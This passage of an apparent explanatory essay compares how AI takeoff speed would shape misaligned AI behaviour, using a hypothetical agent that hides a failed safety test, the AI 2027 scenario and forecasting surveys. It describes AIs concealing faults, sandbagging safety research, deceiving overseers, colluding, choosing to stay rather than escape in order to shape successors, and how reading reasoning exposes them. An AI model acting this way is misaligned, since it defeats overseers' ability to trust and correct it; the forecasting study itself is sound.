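The argument relies on natural selection. AIs are easy to copy and modify, and at least one line of them will probably try to take as many resources as it can. Its successors will tend to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that these AIs start with 1 per cent of all resources and grow by 20 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 10 per cent. They would hold about 44 per cent after 50 years and 91 per cent after 80. The others need not lose anything while there are spare resources in the solar system, but once those run out, anyone who gains resources must take them from someone else. Raemon adds that AIs would experience hundreds or thousands of subjective years in each calendar year, so their values could change within a few calendar years.

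This argument is theoretical, and Raemon describes it as uncertain. Raemon also calls both the post's optimistic assumptions and its 80-year figure very unrealistic.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, challenges a paper on how people could lose influence without a takeover. It argues that people would stop earning wages, but owners of capital would still receive income, and AIs could invest their capital for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax them. Truthful AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to lose control, and only a few countries and companies would have to agree on a response. The piece estimates that if alignment is solved, all of humanity losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

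Much of this assumes that the AIs are trustworthy, which Raemon does not accept. According to the notes, millions of AIs could work on alignment for years at more than 100 times human speed, so partial alignment might not last. Helpful AIs would make later ones better aligned, as in Redwood Research's Basin of Good Deference, while sabotage of the work would be an ordinary case of AIs seeking power. Raemon accepts that AIs could also agree to prevent the outcome, if they did so before competition changed what they cared about.

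Aligning AIs might not prevent the harm that competition causes. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin that business as usual would create a race to the bottom even if everyone's AI were perfectly aligned with its user. He also argued that states gave citizens freedom and education because they needed them in order to compete, and that AI could remove this need. People might also come to prefer AIs that flatter them, while those who want the truth might use AI less and fall behind.

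The reply gives a reason to think it less likely that everyone will lose power, but it leaves a serious risk that most people will. The length of a forecast also matters, because a two-year comparison of gradual change with an explosion would miss a danger that takes decades to develop.

### If AI transforms something else first

An intelligence explosion could also begin in a world that earlier AI had changed. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three possible paths.

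In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough speeds up AI research. The explosion version of the concealment question fits this scenario because it assumes that businesses outside the AI industry use AI as much as they do now. Reviewers and governments would have roughly today's institutions for dealing with far more capable AIs.

On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI speeds up many industries before the intelligence explosion begins. By then, companies would have learned by trial and error how to manage agents of roughly human ability, perhaps including some that hid their faults. Rivals would have had more time and money to build their own AIs. But many people could be out of work, and governments might be struggling to keep up.

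On the third path, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it does much on its own. Reviewers with good AI tools would be more likely to notice that a report omits a faulty result. If the tools were misleading, reviewers might trust the report more than they would today.

Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because it is the easiest to picture. Today's AI already seems close to being able to transform other areas, and technology rarely advances in large jumps. The rapid automation of research at Anthropic and OpenAI weakens this argument somewhat, because AI research is one of the first kinds of work that AI has changed heavily. Forethought also suggests that people could influence the order of these changes, for example by investing early in AI that helps them coordinate. Forecasters who assume an explosion should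 therefore say what they expect to happen before it.

### Behaviours under the three assumptions

The table applies the arguments about speed, timing and the number of AIs to six behaviours. "More likely" means the background scenario gives the same AI more reason or opportunity to behave this way, even if the behaviour remains improbable.

| Behaviour | Static world | Gradual change | Intelligence explosion |
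|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a faulty test result | Less likely: no successor is due, so the fault must stay hidden indefinitely | Less likely: reviewers have two years and better tools to find it | Unclear: people check less, but the AI has less time to benefit |
| Waiting for a successor to seize power | Less likely: no successor is coming | Less likely: people will probably discover the plan during a long wait | More likely: the wait is short, though weak oversight could favour acting at once |
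| A sudden bid for power by one AI | Less likely: the AI gains no further advantage over people or rivals | Less likely: rivals have similar AIs that can help to stop it | More likely: one AI may gain a large lead before others can respond |
| Meeting measured targets at society's expense | Less likely: AI's role in society stays limited | More likely: AI spreads through businesses and public bodies for years | Unclear: AI may not have time to spread, but the problem can arise inside AI companies |
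| Coordinating with other AIs against people | Unclear: agents joined forces in the Hugging Face attack, but nothing here makes this more or less common | Unclear: more AIs are in contact, but those with different goals may expose each other | More likely: one company runs many copies of the same model with little review |
| Revealing its own misalignment in return for payment | Unclear: the AI has no successor to wait for, but no replacement to fear | More likely: developers have time to show that they keep their promises | Unclear: the AI has more reason to accept, but people have less time to make a credible offer |

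## Comparing the assumptions through written scenarios

A written scenario follows particular companies, governments and AIs through time, so unlike a rating such as "more likely", it can explain how a behaviour comes about and what follows from it. The best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that change would be gradual in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

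### Writing a scenario step by step

The writer starts from the present and moves forward a few months at a time. At each step, the writer decides what each important actor knows and wants, describes what it does and why, and works out how this changes the situation for the others. Where a decision could plausibly go either way, the story branches.

Kokotajlo's team wrote about the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again.

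A scenario built from the most likely event at each step is too uneventful to be realistic. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland imagines that something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 67 per cent chance that it happens at least once in three years.

Suppose a forecaster gives the agent with the faulty safety test a 5 per cent chance of hiding the fault under both gradual change and an explosion. Under gradual change, the agent might hide it to finish a task, an auditor might find the omission four months later, and the company would retrain the agent. In an explosion, the misleading report might enter the successor's training data within days, and four months later that successor's successors might be designing the audits. The forecaster would learn from writing out the explosion, but not from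 the 5 per cent figure alone, that the company has to check such reports before training on them.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

The leading company in *AI 2027* is the fictional OpenBrain, which builds AIs mainly to speed up its own research. The story expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI.

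| AI | Date in the story | Research multiplier | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 to 2026 | 1.5, later 2 | Flatters researchers and, in a few staged tests, hides evidence that it failed a task |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly behaves as intended, but repeats the company's line on some subjects |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Is honest only where training can check, and makes weak results look impressive |
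| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 | Secretly does poor work on safety research that might expose it |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Not stated | Manages what its overseers see in order to gain their trust |

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. Growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress, continues at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

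The AIs' behaviour gets worse in the story because training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and the graders can rarely tell whether an AI is honest or only appears to be. Agent-3 fabricates data less often as training continues, but OpenBrain can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

None of these AIs faces the faulty safety test, but their descriptions suggest what each would do. Agent-2 would probably report the fault. Agent-3 might play it down if nobody could check. Agent-4 would hide it if reporting it threatened its plans, and otherwise report it to appear trustworthy. Agent-4 might therefore hide fewer faults than Agent-3 and still be far more dangerous, which a forecast of the concealment rate alone would not show.

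Agent-4 also doesn't try to escape from the company. Lifland told AXRP that an escaped AI could take over little computing power unnoticed, so AIs inside the leading companies would soon surpass it. By staying, Agent-4 can design Agent-5 to serve its own interests and gain influence as the company and then the government come to rely on its advice. Lifland thinks an AI has the strongest reason to escape when it can't pass its goals to a successor and would lose out by staying. Agent-4's choice resembles the earlier one between waiting and acting, except that Agent-4 builds the successor it is waiting for.

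In the story, Agent-4 has to succeed at alignment where OpenBrain's researchers failed. Lifland's main defence is that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much high-quality thought into the problem as they did. That makes success plausible, but Salib's doubts about whether AIs could align their successors still apply.

### The vote that divides the two endings

In September 2027, Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting some effort into doing them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind. After an employee leaks the warnings, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

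In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 behaves more cautiously and builds Agent-5, and by the end of 2027 people have lost any realistic chance of regaining control. Life seems to improve for two years while the AIs build a robot economy. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty that replaces both of them with a system they design together, which secretly serves the AIs instead of people. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 per cent, and says the team didn't think much about the exact timing.

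In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers then question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable AI whose reasoning people can read.

The weeks after the vote are close to a controlled comparison. Agent-4 has the same abilities and goals in both endings, and it lies in both, but its lies fail once its copies can't coordinate them. Later events are less useful because the two endings soon have different AIs as well as different overseers.

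The authors don't present either ending as a recommendation, and the good one depends on luck. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but couldn't make the international politics believable.

*AI 2027* says that AI's progress during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in its scenario. In the scenario, Agent-5 goes into use about two months after the first warnings about Agent-4. At a fifth of that pace, the committee would have ten months, enough for outside researchers to repeat the noise experiment. At five times the pace, it would have about 12 days. The speed of progress could therefore determine how the committee votes, even if Agent-4 behaved identically.

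### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay distinguishes three stages rather than narrating dated events: inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption depends on how fast organisations, habits and laws change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes could injure people.

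In the essay's forecast, people would remain in control by ordinary means, including audits, monitoring, restricted access and systems that fail safely. Supervising AI would become a large part of many jobs. AIs would still cause accidents, and people would misuse them, but developers would usually have a chance to notice a fault before it led to a catastrophe.

The essay gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its developers would switch it off and redesign it. An AI this prone to misreading instructions would never be trusted enough to do enormous damage. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve, and catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. Under their assumptions, an agent might well hide the faulty test, but an audit would probably find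 it, and the company would correct the agent.

This argument is convincing for AIs that fail openly. It is weaker for an AI that behaves well until people trust it, since such an AI would pass the early tests. The case for slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, where agents already write most of the code and people read only a tiny share of what the agents produce. AI could therefore take over AI research even if hospitals adopted it slowly.

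The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. Confidence in ordinary controls is hard to justify after it, but OpenAI's later changes and Astra's better results in most tests are the kind of repair Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Disagreements about speed and about behaviour

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which produced the explosion scenario, disputes six of the essay's claims. Only one of those claims is mainly about how AIs and their overseers would behave at a given speed.

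| Disputed claim | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | Speed |
| AI progress has strict "speed limits" | Speed |
| Superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible | How capable AI can become |
| Control is enough, even without alignment | Behaviour and oversight |
| People can set "speculative" risks aside | Policy |
| People needn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate | Policy |

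The AI Futures Project considers recursive self-improvement the main point of disagreement. That is a dispute about which world the AI will act in.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a "middle ground" between the two positions is hard to find. A forecaster can't create one by averaging the dates, because if one side expects superintelligence in 2030 and the other doesn't expect it at all, a forecast of 2050 represents neither view.

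In November 2025, the two groups set out some points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, roughly AI that could replace people at almost any work. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Both groups regard alignment as unsolved, say that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems, and want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

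The statement narrows the dispute considerably, because Narayanan and Kapoor forecast ordinary, repairable failures for the world they expect and don't claim that the forecast would hold during an intelligence explosion.

The claim about control remains in dispute, but even the explosion scenario gives it some support, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain keeps a misaligned AI under control for weeks by reading its reasoning. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether control would keep working once AIs far surpassed their overseers. To see whether they would still disagree about behaviour if progress were slow, a forecaster could ask both what they would expect from an AI like Agent-4 in a world where each generation of AI lasts two years. If one side still expected overseers to contain it and the other expected it to wait and eventually gain power, their disagreement wouldn't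 be only about speed.

### How the explosion scenario has fared

When the team graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that rate, the AI that surpasses the best human programmers would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027. This conversion is rough because progress accelerates in the story.

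The 65 per cent figure is based on quantities such as benchmark scores, computing power and revenue, none of which measures an AI's dispositions. The scenario makes only a few loose claims about behaviour in 2025. Agents bungle tasks, Agent-1 flatters researchers and hides failures in staged tests, and the most extreme incidents of 2023 and 2024 don't recur in ordinary use. Models already flattered users and sometimes misreported their work when the team wrote the scenario, so it deserves little credit for getting this right. Its distinctive predictions about behaviour begin with Agent-3 in March 2027. The story for 2026 contains nothing like the Hugging Face attack.

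*AI 2027* makes the more distinctive prediction that in March 2027, OpenBrain's AIs will begin to do much of their thinking in a form people can't read. The looped Transformers in OpenAI's Astra are a step in this direction, although Astra still writes out a chain of thought. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs that automate research still think mostly in readable English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the outlook will be better.

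The team has also changed its dates. According to Lifland's interview with AXRP, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's median for an AI that automates coding became 2032, and he expected superintelligence about two years after that, compared with nine months in the story. He gave roughly a one in five chance that this step would take more than ten years. One correction fixed an error in the original model, in which an AI able to double the speed of research would also double the pace of progress, because the model left out the growing difficulty of further improvements.

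Lifland recorded the interview before it came out in August 2026, and he was already considering moving his dates earlier. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to complete tasks that take a person three years before it could automate coding, and he lowered this to one year.

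The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the later dates as a retreat and called the scenario a work of fiction. Its authors reply that 2027 was the most likely year when they published, while their medians were later. Both can be true because the remaining probability is spread over many later years. But the title made this easy to misunderstand, and Lifland accepts that it drew attention to the date. A wrong date is also weak evidence about whether the story correctly describes the behaviour of an AI like Agent-4.

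### Plan A

In July 2026, the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario recommends a deal between the major powers that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that AI would then develop over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the deal bans runaway intelligence explosions and delays superintelligence until 2040 to give people time to solve alignment and share power over the technology widely.

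Plan A would still bring enormous change. Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth "roughly doubling every year" and only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The scenario therefore falls between gradual change and an explosion. The agent with the faulty test would operate during an economic upheaval, but its overseers could study each generation before approving the next.

Because Plan A is a recommendation, its existence isn't evidence that governments will follow it. Lifland agreed when his interviewer described the scenario, then unfinished, as wishful about government decisions but realistic about technical progress on alignment. A forecaster can use the scenario to ask how AIs would behave if such a deal held, but should estimate the chance of the deal separately.

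### Why detail persuades

If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Every added detail lowers the probability of the whole story, yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The steps in a good scenario depend on one another, so a forecaster should ask how likely each step is given the earlier ones. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals Agent-2, which intensifies the race and makes a vote to continue more likely. If the first of ten steps is 80 per cent likely and each later one is 95 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence is about 50 per cent likely.

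An outcome can also be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. Lifland recalls giving only a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the specific goals the AIs acquire in the scenario. But an AI with other misaligned goals might hide a fault for the same reasons. If five mutually exclusive stories each had an 11 per cent chance and all ended in concealment, the total chance of concealment would be at least 55 per cent.

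A forecaster can find out which details matter by removing them one at a time. Without biological weapons, the AIs' behaviour up to 2030 would hardly change. Without the theft, OpenBrain would have a longer lead and the committee might vote to slow down. Even more would change if OpenBrain were not the only leading American company. With several leading companies, the AIs available to the public would probably be closer to the best ones in internal use, but pressure to move fast could be stronger. Lifland told AXRP that the team kept OpenBrain as the sole leader partly because changing this would have meant rewriting the rest of the story, though he now thinks a close race is more likely.

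### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play the companies, governments and AIs, and a facilitator updates the situation after each round of decisions. Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 of these exercises and found that they had to be much more concrete than in ordinary discussion. The exercises also give any one writer less control over the plot. For example, a writer may need a committee to ignore a warning, but the people playing the committee may refuse.

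The results are poor evidence of how often something will happen. The exercises aren't a fair sample of the future, because the players share assumptions and the facilitator sets the pace. Even if they were, and no AI tried to escape in any of 25 exercises, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent by the rule of three. People also can't play an AI far more capable than themselves. *AI 2027* compares forecasting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

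Exercises are more useful for finding which parts of the background affect people's decisions. Several groups could read the same description of the agent with the faulty test, except that half would be told its successor is due in two years and the rest in two weeks. If the two halves chose differently, their reasons might reveal an incentive that the forecaster had overlooked. Testers would still have to try both deadlines on real models, because the exercise measures only how people imagine an AI would respond.

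## Putting probabilities on the comparison

Written scenarios can explain how an agent might come to hide a faulty safety test, but a company deciding how many safety reports to check also needs to know how likely this is. A forecaster can calculate that with the weighted sum introduced earlier, after estimating how likely each world is and how likely concealment is within it. Researchers have published many forecasts about the pace of AI progress but very few about what AIs would do at a given pace. Forecasters can therefore use published work to help set the weights, but they have to estimate most of the probabilities of concealment themselves.

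### What forecasts of AGI's arrival can contribute

Most of the published numbers are dates, which don't show how fast takeoff would be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods behind such forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the survey asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar milestone, the median was 2116, 69 years later.

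Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter predictions and build a track record, reflect news faster than annual surveys. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. But a platform needs a definition of AGI that someone can check, and such definitions are usually easier to meet, which makes the forecast dates earlier. On markets that use real money, long-range questions also tie up bettors' funds for decades.

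Some forecasting models estimate when developers will have as much computing power as a reference point, often the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has systematically replicated the leading models. Other forecasts extend measured trends. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Forecasters can extend this trend to estimate when AIs will be able to do a week's work unaided, but not whether those AIs would report a fault in their work.

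Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, since it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. On shorter-term questions, forecasters have recently been too cautious. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

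The RAND review discloses that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of its text. The researchers directed and revised the drafts and removed errors such as citations of papers that didn't exist, but they missed at least one problem. The published text defines the 2047 milestone in one place as machines outperforming people at every task and in another as machines doing most jobs as well as a typical person, which is much easier to meet. The review is a good guide to the weaknesses of each method, but the original surveys are a more reliable source for their exact definitions.

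### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

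An earlier round of questions came closer to the subject of an intelligence explosion, because the organisers designed it to find out how panellists expected AI to affect AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also notes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster who takes weights from such a panel should therefore consider giving somewhat more weight to scenarios with faster progress.

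In April, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) summarised a separate study of AI's economic effects, which surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. Economic forecasts like these are weak evidence about a software-only intelligence explosion, since economic growth could look normal while it happened.

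Survey percentages are also easy to misread. One question asked panellists what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. An answer of 25 per cent for rapid progress could mean that the panellist expected a quarter of the panel to choose it whatever happened, or that they saw a 25 per cent chance that the whole panel would choose it. Only the second is a 25 per cent probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out this misreading.

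### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Interviews produce fewer numbers than surveys but more of the reasoning behind them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions about how AI would speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and remedies they saw.

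Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 transcripts. They mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 transcripts and data in five. Fifteen participants thought AI would find some parts of research harder than others, and they often expected choosing good ideas to be harder than carrying them out.

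These counts aren't probabilities, since 23 of 25 people could accept that something might happen and all still think it unlikely. The sample wasn't random either, since ten participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. The first author alone identified the themes, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The paper's figures for secrecy don't match well. In its summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for internal use, but in its results, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did.

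For a forecaster, the clearest finding is that academics were more sceptical than company researchers. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research and said their employers encouraged them to discuss recursive improvement. One academic said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have seen the progress up close, but people who already believe in recursive improvement are also more likely to join these companies, which have an incentive to impress investors. A survey's estimate of how likely an explosion is could therefore depend heavily on how many of its respondents work at AI companies.

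In 17 transcripts, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is close to the problem of too few reviewers. But none of the 14 questions was about what an AI would do if that happened. The interviews help with the weights and the reasons behind them, but not with the probability of concealment.

### Questions with conditions attached

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, because a decision-maker can't tell from a bare 20 per cent chance of some event whether a particular action would change it. A few studies have tried this, including a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. This design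 would suit the concealment question, but the pilot did not cover the AIs' behaviour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a way to find questions whose answers would change a forecast. Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled generalist forecasters, looking for events that would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would shift their own forecasts. On average, the interview questions due to resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The factor of nine is uncertain because only eight people made the estimates, although the researchers calculated that chance alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

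One of the resulting questions does concern behaviour, namely whether people will shut down an AI before 2050 because it showed signs of seeking power. The question doesn't specify how fast AI will be progressing. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened some of the questions to the public.

The platform also turned the best-known explosion scenario into a set of questions, which *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced in June 2025. By July 2026 the set had 16 questions. In September 2026, a Metaculus question asked whether anyone would confirm before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had taken a copy of an OpenAI model.

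| Source | What it asks about | AI behaviour? | Stated takeoff speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | Automated research, explosions, risks and remedies | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI's arrival, task lengths, effects by 2040 | No | No |
| METR pilot | Acceleration and social effects, given hypothetical results | No | Partly, through the results |
| Forecasting Research Institute, conditional trees | Events that would change views on extinction | In part | No |
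| ChristianWilliams, *AI 2027* questions | Capabilities, international rivalry, government oversight | Not a stated theme | Not a stated theme |
| Metaculus, Hugging Face question | Whether agents took a model (7 per cent, from 14 forecasters) | Yes | No |

None of these sources has a clear question about what an AI will do at a stated takeoff speed. A platform could ask, "If AI research reaches ten times its 2026 pace before 2030, will an AI company report within the following year that an agent knowingly left a failed safety test out of a report?" This would still measure only the concealment that people discover and admit to, which might fall as review becomes less thorough. If AI research didn't reach that pace in time, the platform would have to cancel the question, and forecasters would gain nothing for their careful thought.

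### The weighted calculation

Suppose a forecaster gives the three worlds these weights and probabilities, all of them invented.

| World | Weight | Probability of concealment | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Gradual change | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Intelligence explosion | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.5% |

The explosion scenario accounts for about three fifths of the total despite having the smallest weight. "Static world" here covers every case in which AI and its overseers change little before the agent finds the faulty test, because a strictly static world would deserve almost no weight. The 20 per cent figure rests on the assumption that weaker review encourages concealment more than the shorter time to benefit discourages it. The earlier comparison did not settle which effect is larger.

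The 6.5 per cent describes the forecaster's uncertainty about one case, not a rate that anyone should expect to observe. If agents came across 1,000 faulty tests, they would hide about 20 in the static world, 50 under gradual change and 200 in an explosion, so a company that prepared for 65 would have planned for the wrong number in all three scenarios.

Now suppose AI research at several companies doubles its pace within a year, with no matching growth in staff or chips. The forecaster thinks this had a 60 per cent chance of happening if an explosion was coming and a 20 per cent chance otherwise, so it is three times as likely under an explosion. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the explosion's weight by three and rescales all the weights to add up to 100 per cent:

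0.20 × 3 / (0.20 × 3 + 0.50 + 0.30) = 0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 43%

The probability of a static world falls to 36 per cent and that of gradual change to 21 per cent. The total becomes 0.36 × 2% + 0.21 × 5% + 0.43 × 20%, which is 10.4 per cent before rounding the weights. The forecast has risen by more than half, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the agent.

### Which input matters most

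A one-point change in the static world's probability moves the total by half a point, while the same change for the explosion moves it by only a fifth of a point. But forecasters can be much more confident about the static world, because they can test the agent under present conditions. The table varies one input at a time, over ranges that reflect this difference in confidence. When the explosion's weight changes, the other two worlds split the remaining weight in the same ratio as before.

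| Input | Range | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment in the static world | 1% to 4% | 6.0% to 7.5% |
| Concealment under gradual change | 2% to 10% | 5.6% to 8.0% |
| Weight of the explosion | 5% to 50% | 4.0% to 11.6% |
| Concealment in an explosion | 2% to 50% | 2.9% to 12.5% |

The total depends most on the agent's behaviour in an explosion, and almost as much on the chance that an explosion happens. It is 3.1 per cent with both at the low end of their ranges and 26.6 per cent with both at the high end.

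How much a forecaster gains from studying takeoff speed depends on how much the agent's expected behaviour differs between speeds. With the original figures, finding out for certain whether an explosion was under way would change the forecast from 6.5 per cent to 20 per cent if it was, or 3.1 per cent if it was not. If the agent were 3.1 per cent likely to hide the fault in both cases, finding out would not change the forecast.

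Research on behaviour also becomes more valuable as an explosion becomes more likely. With the probability of an explosion updated to 43 per cent, the same range of 2 to 50 per cent for concealment in an explosion gives a total probability of concealment between 2.6 and 23 per cent. The probability of concealment in an explosion could change this forecast more than any other input, but it is the least studied because most published forecasting has focused on when AI will reach certain milestones.

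### How the calculation goes wrong

**Correlated inputs.** If the forecaster finds a second piece of evidence that is also three times as likely under an explosion, the weight rises to 69 per cent and the total to 14.8 per cent. This is correct only if the new evidence is independent of the earlier evidence. If it is a survey of experts who had read about the same doubling of pace, the total should stay near 10.4 per cent. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and computing models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. This is a reason to treat the agreement between methods as weaker evidence.

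Averaging several people's inputs before multiplying them can also distort the result. Suppose one forecaster gives an explosion a 10 per cent chance and concealment within it 5 per cent, while another says 50 and 45 per cent. Multiplying their average answers puts the explosion's contribution at 7.5 per cent, but the average of their own contributions is 11.5 per cent, because the person who expects an explosion also expects more concealment. Forecasters can differ far more than this. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people, a concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and a sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

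**Reading a conditional probability as an effect.** The agent has a 20 per cent chance of hiding the fault in an explosion and 5 per cent under gradual change. It is tempting to conclude that slowing AI down would cut concealment by three quarters. But suppose speed has no effect on the agent. Careless companies train agents that hide faults 24 per cent of the time, and careful companies train agents that do so 4 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of companies are careless in worlds with an explosion and 5 per cent are careless under gradual change, the probabilities are:

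Explosion: 0.80 × 24% + 0.20 × 4% = 20%

Gradual change: 0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 4% = 5%

In this example, if a government slowed down a careless company, the company's agents would still hide 24 per cent of faults. The weighted sum is correct under either explanation, so it can't show which one is true, but tests that change only the deadline or only the amount of review could.

**Missing intermediate worlds.** Suppose the forecaster adds a world between gradual change and an explosion, and gives it a weight of 20 per cent and a 12 per cent chance of concealment. The weights of the other worlds fall to 40, 25 and 15 per cent. The total probability of concealment rises slightly, to about 7.5 per cent, but the explosion's share of that total falls from three fifths to two fifths. A company that had prepared only for an explosion would have reason to prepare for the intermediate case too.

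Surveys can have the same gap. One critic complained that even the slowest option in the institute's question about 2030 described something close to AGI, which left panellists who expected less with no suitable choice.

A forecast can change what it predicts. Gordon Moore called his prediction about computer chips "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose if they fell behind the curve. A widely believed forecast of an intelligence explosion could likewise make one more likely by attracting money and researchers. A forecast of concealment could make concealment less likely. If a company read the 20 per cent figure and began checking every safety report, agents might hide far fewer faults, and the forecast would look mistaken even though it had been useful. Forecasters can allow for this by recording their assumptions about review when they make the forecast,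 and scoring it only against cases in which those assumptions held.

### Observations that should change the forecast

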